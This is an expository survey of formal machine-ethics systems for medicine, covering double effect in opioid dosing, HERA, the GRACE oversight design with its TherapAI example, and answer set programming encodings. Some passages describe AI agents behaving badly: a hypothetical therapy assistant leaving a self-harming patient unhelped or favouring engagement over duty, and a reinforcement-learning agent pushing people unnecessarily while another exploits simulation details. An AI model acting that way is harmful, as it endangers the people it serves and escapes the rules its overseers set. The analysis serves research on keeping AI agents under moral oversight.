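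The evidence on opioids is harder to interpret. Boland (2022), in *Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with Cancer*, describes 13 studies of patients in their last days or weeks. Some linked higher doses with shorter survival, some with longer survival, and some with neither. In the best of these studies, patients on the lowest doses lived for 27 days on average, compared with 12 days for those on slightly higher doses. If the drug itself were killing patients, one might expect survival to keep falling as doses rose further, but it did not.

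Six of seven longer-term studies linked opioids with shorter survival, but patients with aggressive cancers tend to have more pain and so need more opioids. In one study of 1,739 adults, patients taking opioids had a 59% higher risk of death. Adjusting for a marker of inflammation reduced this to 38%, so the disease probably explains at least part of the link. Boland concludes that nobody has shown that opioids cause the shorter survival, and that doctors should keep using them for cancer pain. *End-of-Life and Palliative Care in a Critical Care Setting* reports that most studies in intensive care find no link between doses and the time of death, though one linked higher doses with a later death and another with an earlier one.

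A carefully adjusted dose given in a patient's last days therefore probably does not hasten death, so the doctor does not need the doctrine of double effect to justify it. The doctrine matters more when the dose is unusually high or the patient might have lived for weeks. Overestimating the danger also does harm, because doctors who fear that opioids hasten death may leave patients in pain, as Sathornviriyapong, Nagaviroj and Anothaisintawee (2016) note in *The association between different opioid doses and the survival*.

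### Five conditions, four of them programmed

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes the doctrine in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. This logic extends the event calculus, which is used to work out what is true at each moment as events make conditions such as "the patient is in pain" begin or end. The extension adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do.

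Intention needs its own operator because ordinary logic lets one name for a thing replace another. Suppose a nurse intends to give the contents of a syringe without knowing that they are a lethal dose. A program that treated intention as an ordinary relation would infer that she intends to give a lethal dose, but the calculus blocks that inference.

In this version of the doctrine, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

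1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its net utility is greater than a positive number, γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not implement the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about situations that do not exist, which is computationally hard. A doctor meets this condition if she would gladly switch to a drug that relieved the pain without hastening death. A doctor who gives morphine for the pain but is pleased that the patient will die sooner might meet the first four conditions and fail the fifth.

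The printed formula for the first condition does not match its description. If O(not α) means that the agent ought not to do α, the formula is, in simplified form:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(not α)

Γ is the agent's background knowledge, ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not", so the formula requires that the agent cannot prove that the action is not forbidden. This is one negation too many. An action that a hospital's code clearly forbids would pass the test, because a consistent agent cannot prove that the action is not forbidden, and an action that the code clearly permits would fail it.

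There are two ways to correct this. The condition Γ ⊬ O(not α), where ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove", permits an action unless the program can prove that it is forbidden. The condition Γ ⊢ ¬O(not α) permits it only if the program can prove that it is not forbidden. If the code has no rule about a new drug, for example, the first condition would let a robot give the drug and the second would not.

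For the second condition, the program adds the utilities of everything the action starts and subtracts the utilities of everything it ends, at each moment up to a time limit called the horizon. The third condition also requires the action to pass the second when only the intended benefit is counted against the harm. Suppose γ is 3 and a drug gives relief with a utility of 6, brings an earlier death with a utility of −4 and frees a hospital bed with a utility of 5. The total is 7, but if the doctor intends only the relief, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, which is below γ.

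To test whether a harm is a means to the benefit, the program removes everything involved in the harm from its description of the world and checks whether the benefit still occurs. If it does, the harm is a side effect. Here too the printed formula seems to reverse this procedure, since it removes the statements that do not mention those things and keeps the ones that do.

### The two trolley simulations

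Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5. If we count each death once and treat preventing a death as ending one, both actions have a net utility of 2 − 1 = 1 and meet the second condition.

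Under the means test, the program permits switching the trolley because this would save the two people even if no one were on the side track. It rejects pushing someone in front of the trolley because nothing would stop the trolley without that person. The calculations took less than three seconds for each dilemma.

These verdicts fit the pattern psychologists had found in people's answers to such dilemmas. However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried only two cases, which differ only in the fourth condition. The simulations show that a computer can check the conditions, but they provide little evidence that the conditions give the right answers in other cases.

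### Morphine and a lethal injection

The medical example works the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that relieving a dying patient's pain is worth 10, his earlier death is worth −4, and γ is 3. Suppose also that the code forbids neither drug in the table and that the doctor says she intends only to relieve the pain.

| Condition | Morphine | Lethal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden | Pass | Pass |
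| Net utility above 3 | Pass (10 − 4 = 6) | Pass (10 − 4 = 6) |
| Only good effects intended | Pass | Pass, if we accept what she says |
| Harm not a means | Pass | Fail |

The morphine would relieve the patient's pain even if it did not hasten his death, whereas the injection relieves pain only by killing him. A utilitarian program would score both drugs at 6 and could not distinguish them. The means condition is a hard constraint, so the injection would fail it even if the relief were worth 1,000.

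The table follows the fourth condition as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state it in words. Their computational test is less reliable here because the harm and the benefit happen to the same person. Removing the patient from the description removes both his death and his relief, so the test can classify death as a means even when the drug is morphine. They acknowledge that the definition becomes unintuitive when two events share an object, and give the example of a bat hitting a window.

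The result then depends on how the designer encodes relief. The definition requires a means to come before its end, so morphine passes if she records comfort as a condition that stops when the patient dies. If she records relief as the absence of pain, the test can be wrong in the opposite way and permit even the lethal injection, because a world without the patient contains no pain of his, and his death therefore seems to make no difference.

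### Choosing γ

The morphine has a net utility of 6, so it passes if γ is 3. If γ is 8, it fails and the doctor has to leave the patient in pain, even though her intention is the same. If γ is 0.5, the value used in the trolley simulations, she could accept an earlier death for relief only slightly more valuable than the life lost. No fact about logic or pharmacology makes one of these values correct, so whoever sets γ is deciding how much suffering justifies an earlier death.

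The value of γ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. If a designer multiplies all the utilities by ten and leaves γ at 3, the morphine scores 60 and the threshold becomes almost irrelevant. And because the condition uses a difference instead of a ratio, relief worth 100 and an earlier death worth −94 pass by the same margin as 10 and −4.

The choice of horizon can change the answer too. Suppose the drug gives the patient relief worth 5 a day for two days, and he then dies two days earlier than he would have without it. If being dead is worth −2 a day, a four-day horizon gives 10 − 4 = 6. A seven-day horizon gives 10 − 10 = 0, because it includes three more days when he would have been dead anyway. To avoid this, the designer has to set the value of being dead to zero from the day he would have died without the drug.

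The conditions also don't require comparing an action with its alternatives, as clinicians are expected to do. If a smaller dose gave relief worth 9 and reduced the harm to −1, its net utility would be 8. The original dose, with a net utility of 6, would still pass because the program compares each action only with γ. Surges and colleagues would require the smaller dose if it gave adequate relief. Under their framework, deep sedation for moderate symptoms does not count as palliative sedation.

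### HERA and its causal models

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a program that can evaluate the same case by several principles. More people are likely to accept the answer if the principles agree, and a robot can pause and ask someone if they don't.

The program represents a case as a causal agency model. A designer lists the available actions and their possible consequences, and writes an equation for each consequence that determines whether it occurs. She also assigns a utility to each action and consequence and lists what the agent intends by each action. One thing causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. To check this, the program sets the first to false, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates the second.

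In the main care example, a robot wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The model is a chain:

- false belief := lie
- motivation := false belief
- exercise := motivation
- health := exercise

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only that he should be healthy.

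| Principle | Lie | Do not lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |

The utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total, so it permits lying, which scores −1 + 5 = 4, and not the alternative, which scores −5. Under double effect, the lie fails only the condition that a harm must not be the means to a benefit. When the program sets the variable for Mr Smith's false belief to false, he no longer exercises and his health does not improve, so the robot is using the false belief to produce the benefit. The Pareto principle rules out an action only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health but worse for his beliefs, so the principle permits both lying and not lying.

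Lindner and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the robot may refrain from telling the lie. In their table, they mark double effect as not applicable to refraining, since refraining causes nothing in their models, but in their text they call it permissible. Their definition requires the agent to intend some good consequence, so applied literally it would forbid refraining and leave the robot with no permissible action.

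HERA handles the two drugs better than the test that removes the patient. For morphine, the equations are "relief := drug" and "death := drug". Setting death to false leaves the relief in place, so death is a side effect. For the lethal injection, the equations are "death := drug" and "relief := death". Setting death to false removes the relief, so death is the means to relief. HERA's version of double effect therefore permits the morphine and forbids the injection. On utility, it requires only that the net utility be above zero, which amounts to setting γ at 0.

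HERA's definition of cause creates a different problem in cases about dying patients. In another of the dilemmas, a boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard. Double effect permits this in HERA because he would have drowned anyway, so the crew's action does not count as a cause of his death. The same reasoning would permit a morphine overdose for a terminally ill patient if the model recorded only that the patient dies. To prevent this, the designer has to use a more precise consequence, such as "dies this week".

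The utilities do not have to be certain. HERA can hold several models with different values and assign each a probability, which it updates when people praise or condemn something. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot is uncertain whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. After it observes praise for a cake and condemnation of a death, the probability it assigns to killing being permissible under the utilitarian principle falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

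HERA can also give reasons for its judgments. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney search for the facts that were necessary or sufficient for a verdict, so that a robot can explain, for instance, that an action is wrong because it causes someone's death. Finding these reasons for double effect took several minutes on an ordinary computer, even in a simple trolley case. They also point out that a verdict depends on how the case is described as well as on the principle. A rule against bad actions forbids pulling the lever if the designer gives that action a negative value, but permits it if the value is zero.

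### Objections to the doctrine

Palliative sedation may fail the means test. The doctor gives the drug to stop the patient's suffering by reducing his consciousness. If losing awareness is a harm, the doctor intends that harm as a means, so the doctrine forbids the sedation even if it does not shorten life. A defender could reply that unconsciousness is not bad for someone whose waking life has become unbearable. This is plausible for a patient in agony, but less so for one who still wants to talk to his family between bouts of pain. In a program, the verdict depends on whether the designer enters zero or a negative number for unconsciousness.

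Another objection is that intention should not decide what is permissible. Two doctors could give the same dose to similar patients with the same result, one to relieve pain and the other to cause death, and the doctrine would condemn only the second. It is also unclear what intention includes. *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation* (Juth, Lindblad and colleagues, 2010) argues that the earlier European guidance overlooked an ambiguity in the concept of intention when it distinguished sedation from "slow euthanasia". A doctor who sedates a patient until death may foresee and even welcome that death, and people disagree about whether that counts as intending it.

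Defenders can answer that different intentions usually lead to different conduct. A doctor who wants to relieve pain stops raising the dose once the pain is under control, while one who wants the patient to die has a reason to keep raising it. Dosing records are therefore some evidence of intention, though not proof. The distinction also applies in practice. In a Belgian study in Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina's review, doctors reported an explicit intention to shorten life in 3% of cases of continuous deep sedation.

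A doctor might also claim that she gives a lethal injection only to end the pain and merely foresees the death. The means condition still forbids the injection because it considers how the drug works, whatever she says about her aims. But the condition may be too strict, since most people accept some actions whose benefit depends on a harm. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect that allows such actions if the agent does not intend the harm. However, a program that used this doctrine would again have to know the agent's intention.

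### Reading intention from a model

In both programs, the agent's intentions come from what the programmers enter. In the trolley simulations, the programmers state that the agent ought to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus turns an obligation the agent recognises into an intention. In HERA, the designer lists the intentions directly. An advisory program built this way could check whether a doctor's stated aim is consistent with the doctrine, but it could not detect that a doctor who entered "relieve pain" actually intended her patient's death.

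Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions cannot be inferred from utilities, because agents do not intend everything they value. Someone may value winning a million dollars without intending to win it, knowing that it is out of reach. They also imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both choose the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. The cars have the same utility function and do the same thing, yet only the one that does not intend to kill the dog complies with the doctrine.

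Formal tests of double effect require a system to disclose its intentions and prohibitions before anyone can verify it. Some planning programs can do this easily because a person gives them an explicit goal. A system whose internal workings nobody can inspect could only report its intentions, and the report might be false. Even a system with an explicit goal would need a reliable way to check whether harm is the means to that goal. A robot with the goal "no pain", for example, could achieve it with morphine or by killing the patient.

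### Permission, duty and consent

A medical adviser also needs to know what a doctor must do, and the doctrine covers only what a doctor may do. *Deep and Continuous Palliative Sedation* (2025) describes a man with cancer who will probably die within two days and whose breathlessness only deep sedation can relieve. He has refused artificial food and fluids in advance, and his doctor, fearing prosecution, will not sedate him. Double effect could permit sedation, but a separate rule would have to oblige the doctor to offer it.

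Second, none of the conditions requires the patient's consent. In the Belgian study, medical specialists reported sedating 28% of their patients without consent from the patient or family, compared with 5% for general practitioners. Such a sedation could meet all four programmed conditions if it relieved severe suffering. To prevent this, the hospital's code must forbid sedation without valid consent, with a defined exception for emergencies, and the program must check that rule under the first condition. The prohibition would not stop the sedation with the formula as printed.

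## GRACE: a therapy assistant whose duties limit its choices

The double-effect programs check prohibitions and add up utilities in a single list of conditions. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose giving the two jobs to separate parts of a system. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, is a design for controlling almost any AI agent. The main example is TherapAI, an imaginary language model that provides psychotherapy, though Jahn and colleagues say they do not endorse a hasty use of AI in therapy.

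A moral module uses symbolic logic to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which contains the language model, then picks the permitted action that best serves its goal, in this case effective therapy. A final component, the Guard, blocks any action that does not fit a permitted type, such as calling the wrong number to report an emergency. A moral adviser outside the system, which could be a clinician, an expert committee or another source of moral guidance, reviews what the assistant did and corrects it.

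The moral module works with types of action, such as "report a risk of harm", because people's duties apply to types of action. A therapist has a duty to protect a patient's privacy, for example, but can do so with many different sentences and has no duty to choose a particular one.

Most current AI agents combine their goals with their moral limits. Jahn and colleagues argue that this makes an agent's decisions hard to understand, challenge and verify, and that the limits may fail in unfamiliar situations. With a separate module for the limits, someone who objects to a decision can find and change the rule behind it.

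### Horty's default logic

The moral module uses default logic, which John Horty adapted to moral reasoning. Horty also developed the stit logic behind the intensive-care robots. A default is a rule that holds unless something overrides it, so it is a natural way to write a prima facie duty. Horty (2012) treats a reason as the condition of a default. For example, the fact that someone is drowning is a reason to rescue them because a default connects the two.

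A default theory has three parts:

- W, a set of facts
- D, a set of defaults of the form X → Y ("if X, then normally Y")
- <, a priority ordering, which may leave some pairs of defaults unranked

The program looks for sets of defaults that a rational agent could accept together. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, an earlier version of the design, set out Horty's test. A default is binding relative to a set S if it meets three conditions:

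1. W and the conclusions of S imply the default's condition, which triggers it.
2. W and the conclusions of S do not contradict the default's conclusion.
3. No triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that, together with W, contradicts this one's.

Horty calls S a proper scenario if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it.

Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review with the same title as Horty's book, explains the idea with a standard example. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. One default states that Quakers are pacifists, and another that Republicans are not. Either default can form a proper scenario, but only without the other, because their conclusions contradict each other. If the Quaker default has priority, it defeats the Republican one, leaving only the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist.

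### Three duties and two messages

TherapAI starts with two default rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. Wishes have priority over privacy, so if a patient wants his sister to know where he is, the assistant can tell her.

A depressed patient then writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The moral module has to translate this message into logic to recognise the relevant facts. It finds that the patient's location is private and that he has not expressed a wish. The only permitted type of action is therefore to protect his location. The language model cannot send help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing.

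The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module had not listed reporting as a permitted type of action, so the fault lay in its rules and not in the language model's choice. The module adds a third default, which is to report harm if it is foreseeable. It ranks this default above privacy, the only default the message triggered, but not above the patient's wishes.

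Later, the assistant receives the same message with a request not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting defeats privacy but conflicts with the patient's wish, and the module does not rank reporting against that wish.

| Message | Duties that apply | Permitted types of action |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, before the correction | Privacy | Protect his location |
| Self-harm, after the correction | Privacy, reporting | Report the danger |
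| Self-harm and "do not intervene", after the correction | Privacy, wishes, reporting | Report the danger or follow his wish |

Privacy is missing from the last row even if the assistant follows the patient's wish. Under the third condition of Horty's test, a higher-ranked duty that applies can defeat a lower one whether or not the program follows the higher one. The duty to report therefore cancels the duty to protect privacy even when the assistant decides not to report. The patient then loses that protection even though keeping his location private would have no downside.

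The list of permitted types is also ambiguous. Suppose a patient gives his address and asks not to discuss his family. The assistant can keep the address private and avoid the subject of his family, so it should do both, but the list would again contain two types. Jahn and colleagues require an action to fit at least one permitted type, which would let the assistant reveal the address as long as it didn't discuss his family. Baum and colleagues avoid this by selecting one proper scenario and requiring the agent to fulfil every duty in it.

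### What a correction teaches

The adviser only has to say what the assistant should have done and why, as people often do when they criticise someone, and does not have to write a complete moral theory in advance. GRACE adds the adviser's reason directly as a rule, whereas MedEthEx, which also learned from individual verdicts, searched for numerical limits that fitted all of them.

The ranking the module learns can depend on an irrelevant detail. Suppose the patient's first message had also asked the assistant not to talk about his family. That request would have triggered the default about wishes, so the correction would have placed reporting above wishes as well as privacy. When the patient later asked the assistant not to intervene, the module would have permitted only reporting, even though the adviser had expressed no view on whether his refusal of help should count.

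A correction can also apply too widely. Suppose the adviser does rank reporting above wishes after the second message. The religious patient from the antibiotic case then tells the assistant that he is refusing the drug and asks it not to intervene. His death is foreseeable, so the assistant reports him. The adviser thinks this man's refusal should stand and replies that the assistant should have followed his explicit wish.

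If the program recorded this correction too, each duty would have priority over the other. By the third condition, each would defeat the other and neither would be binding. Privacy would not be binding either, because reporting would still defeat it. The next patient who announced self-harm and asked for no intervention would trigger three duties, none of which would be binding. A valid priority ordering cannot contain such a loop, but the learning procedure has no step that prevents one. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

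The adviser's two verdicts are consistent because one patient is in a crisis and the other has a settled conviction. The adviser has to include that difference in the reason. GRACE allows this because a condition can combine several facts. For example, a default could have the assistant follow a patient's wish only if the decision is autonomous. Horty's theory also has a version in which further reasons determine the priorities, so the ranking can change from case to case.

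### When the priorities do not settle the conflict

In the original example, the moral module passes both options to the decision module. The language model proposes calling for help because this best fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy. Most clinicians would probably welcome this decision, but it came from the part of the system designed to pursue usefulness.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of duty from utility. The main moral question in the case is whether to override a suicidal patient's wish, and the moral module does not settle it. If a company instead measured the assistant's success by how long patients kept using it, the model might follow the wish because reporting a patient could make him leave. Both choices are on the permitted list, so the system would treat either as morally acceptable. The reasons for the choice would also be inside the language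 model, where Jahn and colleagues did not want moral reasoning to be hidden.

GRACE works like lexical priority here, since usefulness determines the choice only when the duties do not. Two duties may be unranked because they are equally strong or because nobody has yet considered a case in which they conflict. The second explanation applies here, since the patient had expressed no wish when the adviser made the correction. GRACE leaves the choice to the language model in both cases.

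Jahn and colleagues argue that the decision module should make the choice because it can use information the rules lack. It can estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed, while a rule about "foreseeable" harm does not. They allow it to choose the option that is best "in an instrumental or overall sense", so they do not intend it to consider only its narrow goal. The adviser also keeps the final say and can add a ranking afterwards, but this would be too late for the first patient.

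Their earlier designs chose between unresolved duties at random. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) explains that this prevents paralysis like that of the philosophical donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. A random choice keeps usefulness out of the moral decision, but it would leave about half of such patients without help. Thomason's review had already raised this difficulty, noting that an agent with several coherent plans needs a reasoned way to choose between them, and that what all the plans have in common may not be a plan.

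This supports the claim that something beyond the priorities must decide, but not the claim that the module pursuing the assistant's goal should do so. The language model could estimate the risk and pass the estimate to the moral module as a fact. The system could also refer unranked conflicts to a clinician, as the intensive-care robots refer undecided cases to their overseers. The clinician would have to be available immediately, because the assistant is in effect following the patient's wish while it waits.

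### What researchers have built and measured

TherapAI is hypothetical, and Jahn and colleagues report no experiment with it. They cite two proof-of-concept systems by Dargasz, both with software releases from January 2026. Rbama applies the approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and guardiance applies it to language models. Jahn and colleagues say the systems show the approach is feasible, but they give no measurements for either.

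Dargasz's thesis reports results for a reinforcement-learning agent of this kind. The agent delivers a package in a small grid world where a narrow bridge joins two shores. It may meet someone on the bridge and could push them into the water, and someone else may fall in and need rescuing. Separate neural networks learned to deliver the package, to rescue people and to predict which moves would push someone. A program with fixed rules then acted as the adviser for 100 episodes and taught the agent that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing anyone.

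Dargasz compared this agent with one that learned from a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. Each ran for 1,000 test episodes.

| | Agent with ranked duties | Agent with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes in which it carried out the rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes in which it pushed someone | 44 | 0 |

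The agent with ranked duties learned what its adviser taught, since it pushed people only in the 44 episodes where it detected a conflict between the duties. But the other agent also rescued everyone who fell in, and it pushed nobody because it had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It made more rescues because it went to where a person would fall and waited there, while the agent with ranked duties often finished its delivery first.

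Dargasz replies that the adviser did not know how long a person would take to drown, so ranking rescue first was reasonable, and that the other agent had exploited details of one simulation. This justifies the ranking, but the agent still pushed people unnecessarily. In a further test, each episode began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone into the water. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent succeeded in 761 of 1,000 rescues and pushed someone 456 times. With a 30% chance, it succeeded in 413 and pushed someone 450 times. It ranked the duties the same way in both cases because its rules did not include probabilities.

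The thesis provides better evidence for building the system in separate parts. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both agents mostly failed to rescue them. Retraining only the rescue network fixed the agent with ranked duties, while the other agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating that weight exceeded the two-hour limit.

But the parts could not always learn separately. In a world with two bridges, a person permanently blocked one. An agent trained without the rule against pushing kept trying to cross there once the rule was in force, and delivered no packages in 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz also applied the rule during training, the agent learned to use the other bridge and delivered all 1,000. A therapy assistant might have a similar problem if its language model learned methods that the moral module later prohibited.

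How the agent fulfilled a duty also depended partly on the rewards used in training. The adviser expected it to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid the final push, the one action that carried a penalty. The rescue network earned its reward once nobody remained in the water, so it started with the nearest person. In one case, the agent pushed someone in on its way to a rescue and then saved that person first. The logic correctly identified the duty to rescue but did not control the order of the rescues.

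Jahn and colleagues are developing a full open-source version of GRACE. They plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce usefulness, how much computation they add, and how reliably agents follow them in new situations. They also plan studies with human overseers to test whether the system can learn from real advice and whether its justifications are good. Testing only whether the assistant follows its rules would not evaluate its choice in the self-harm case, because both reporting the patient and leaving him alone comply with the rules.

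## Translating clinical rules and cases into logic

Before TherapAI could apply its rules to the patient in the park, its moral module had to turn his message into logical facts. Every program of this kind has to encode its input, whether that is a simplified story, as in MoralDM, or a clinician's answers to questions, as in MedEthEx.

A program that checks proofs will find a step that does not follow from the encoded premises, but it will not detect a translation error, in which the premises themselves misstate the rule or the patient's situation. If someone encodes "respect a competent refusal" as "respect a refusal", a prover can validly show that doctors must leave a delirious patient who refuses treatment untreated.

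### What has to be encoded

A designer first has to list the options, because a program cannot recommend one that nobody entered. She then has to state what each option would cause and whose interests count. These might be only the patient's interests, or also those of relatives, other patients on the ward and people waiting for the same bed. Finally, she has to decide what the words in the rules mean.

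If graver decisions require better understanding, as Buchanan and Brock thought, a man can be competent to refuse a sleeping pill but not to refuse heart surgery. The program then has to represent competence separately for each decision, as *competent(patient, decision)*. The shorter *competent(patient)* treats competence as a property of the person, so an assessment made for the sleeping pill would also determine whether he is competent to refuse the surgery.

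Doctors may call a treatment "futile" because it cannot have its intended physical effect, because it has a negligible chance of helping, or because it would only prolong a life they consider too poor to justify it. A ventilator that keeps a permanently unconscious patient alive is futile in the last sense but not the first. A rule that doctors need not offer futile treatment therefore applies to the ventilator under one definition and not under the other. The last sense also includes a judgment about the value of a life, which looks like a medical finding once someone enters it as a fact.

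"Justice" is also ambiguous. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides it into meeting the greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing equally and producing the most benefit overall. Suppose four children want the last place in a drug trial. Meeting the greatest need favors the sickest child, correcting disadvantage favors the one diagnosed late because no specialist worked nearby, and producing the most benefit favors the one most likely to respond to the drug. Sharing equally supports a lottery, which would give the fourth child, who has no special claim, the same chance as the others.

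Doctors disagree about how to encode cases even when they share a set of labels. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two options each and labelled whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards each of the four principles. Eight physicians then relabelled the dilemmas without seeing the original labels. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of labels on average. Of the disagreements, 83% were about whether a principle was at stake at all, rather than whether an option promoted or violated it.

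Chandak and colleagues had used the original labels to work out which principles 12 language models favoured. When they repeated the calculation on the same decisions with the physicians' labels, the top principle stayed the same for only six models, and the full ranking for only two.

### A refusal rule in answer set programming

Several of the projects below use answer set programming, a way of writing rules for a program called a solver. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) explain in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, each rule has a head and a body, and the head must be true if everything in the body is true. A fact is a rule with no body. Rules with no head are called constraints, and they forbid the conditions in the body from all being true at once. The solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules and in which some rule supports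 each conclusion.

A rule for competent refusals, with an exception, could look like this:

```
forbidden(treat(P,T)) :- refuses(P,T), adult(P),
                         not incapable(P,T),
                         not exception(P,T).
exception(P,T) :- pressured(P,T).
```

P stands for any patient, T for any treatment, and ":-" for "if". Treating an adult who refuses is forbidden unless the patient is incapable of making this decision or an exception applies. The last line makes pressure from other people an exception. From the facts *adult(adam)* and *refuses(adam, antibiotic)*, the solver derives that giving Adam the antibiotic is forbidden. Adding *pressured(adam, antibiotic)* removes that conclusion.

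Answer set programming and Horty's default logic are both nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Nonmonotonic logics suit medicine because most clinical rules have exceptions. *Medical Treatment Conflict Resolving in Answer Set Programming* describes an earlier use of answer set programming for patients with several symptoms whose treatments cannot be given together.

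Here, "not" means that the solver cannot derive something, so a missing fact counts as false. In the rule above, a patient whose capacity nobody has assessed counts as capable, which fits the presumption in English law that adults have capacity. If the designer had written *competent(P,T)* instead of *not incapable(P,T)*, that patient would lose the protection. Both versions are natural translations of "respect competent refusals", and they give the same result for every patient with a complete record.

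Answer set programming also has a stronger negation, written with a minus sign, which requires an explicit record that something is false. A designer can use it to distinguish "not pressured" from "nobody asked", but only if she notices that the difference matters.

A program can have several answer sets. For example, if a guideline recommends a scan, a biopsy or both, the solver returns one answer set for each possibility. If the constraints conflict, it returns none. This is safer than the behavior of the intensive-care robots' prover, which could derive any conclusion from a contradictory code.

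### One case under eight principles

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use answer set programming to keep facts apart from ethics. They criticise earlier programs in which the programmer simply stated that an action was an intentional killing, because the moral conclusion was then already in the input. Their framework has four modules:

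- The action model works out what happens after each action.
- The causal model traces which events led to which.
- The model of the Good determines which events are good or bad, and how much they count.
- The model of the Right uses the other modules to determine which actions are permissible.

The first two contain no ethics. A user can therefore replace one ethical module, leave everything else as it was and see what changes.

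In the main example, a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. One of the treatments, Gamma, cures 50 patients, but 30 of them survive only because they receive organs from the 30 patients it kills. The table shows the results for 100 patients and the scores calculated from the two models of the Good that Berreby and colleagues tried.

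| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Score if the Good is helping | Score if the Good is respecting the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Under the first model, a cure counts for a treatment and a death counts against it. Under the second, a treatment gets credit for every patient whose right to life it does not violate, including patients it fails to help. The next table lists the treatments that each principle permits.

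| Principle | Permitted if the Good is helping | Permitted if the Good is respecting the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | All | All |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal to costs | Beta, Gamma | All |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All | All |
| Professional code against killing | None | None |
| Kant's rule against using people | None | None |
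| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha, although neither the principle nor the medical facts have changed. The choice of options affects the result as much. Berreby and colleagues left out the option of giving no treatment. If a designer added it as an action that leaves all 100 patients unchanged, it would score 0 under the first model and 100 under the second. Act utilitarianism would then forbid all three treatments under the second model.

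Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, which kills more people than it cures, because the designers put all three treatments under one rule about "uncertain cures" and that rule's total utility is positive. It would not permit Alpha if Alpha had its own rule.

The framework infers some morally important facts that other programs take as input. For instance, it infers that Gamma uses deaths as a means by finding a chain from the deaths to the cures, and double effect then rules Gamma out. But the chain exists only because a programmer wrote a line stating that the deaths benefit other patients. If she had instead entered 50 cures as a direct effect of Gamma, which is also true in a sense, double effect would have permitted it.

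Some of the encoded principles are doubtful translations. Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as a means, but the encoded version forbids any action that affects people in a way that is not its aim. It would forbid giving a drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth, because leaving someone unchanged is not the aim of giving the drug. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one of many possible translations.

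The printed code also misspells a name. To check whether the harm outweighs the benefit, the double-effect rule uses a verdict called "benefitsCosts", which is called "benCosts" everywhere else. No rule can derive the misspelt verdict, so the solver treats it as false. No treatment can then fail that condition, and Alpha would become permissible. Alpha is forbidden in the published results, so the researchers probably ran a correct version. A solver might print a warning about the unknown name, but it would still return an answer that follows from the rules as written.

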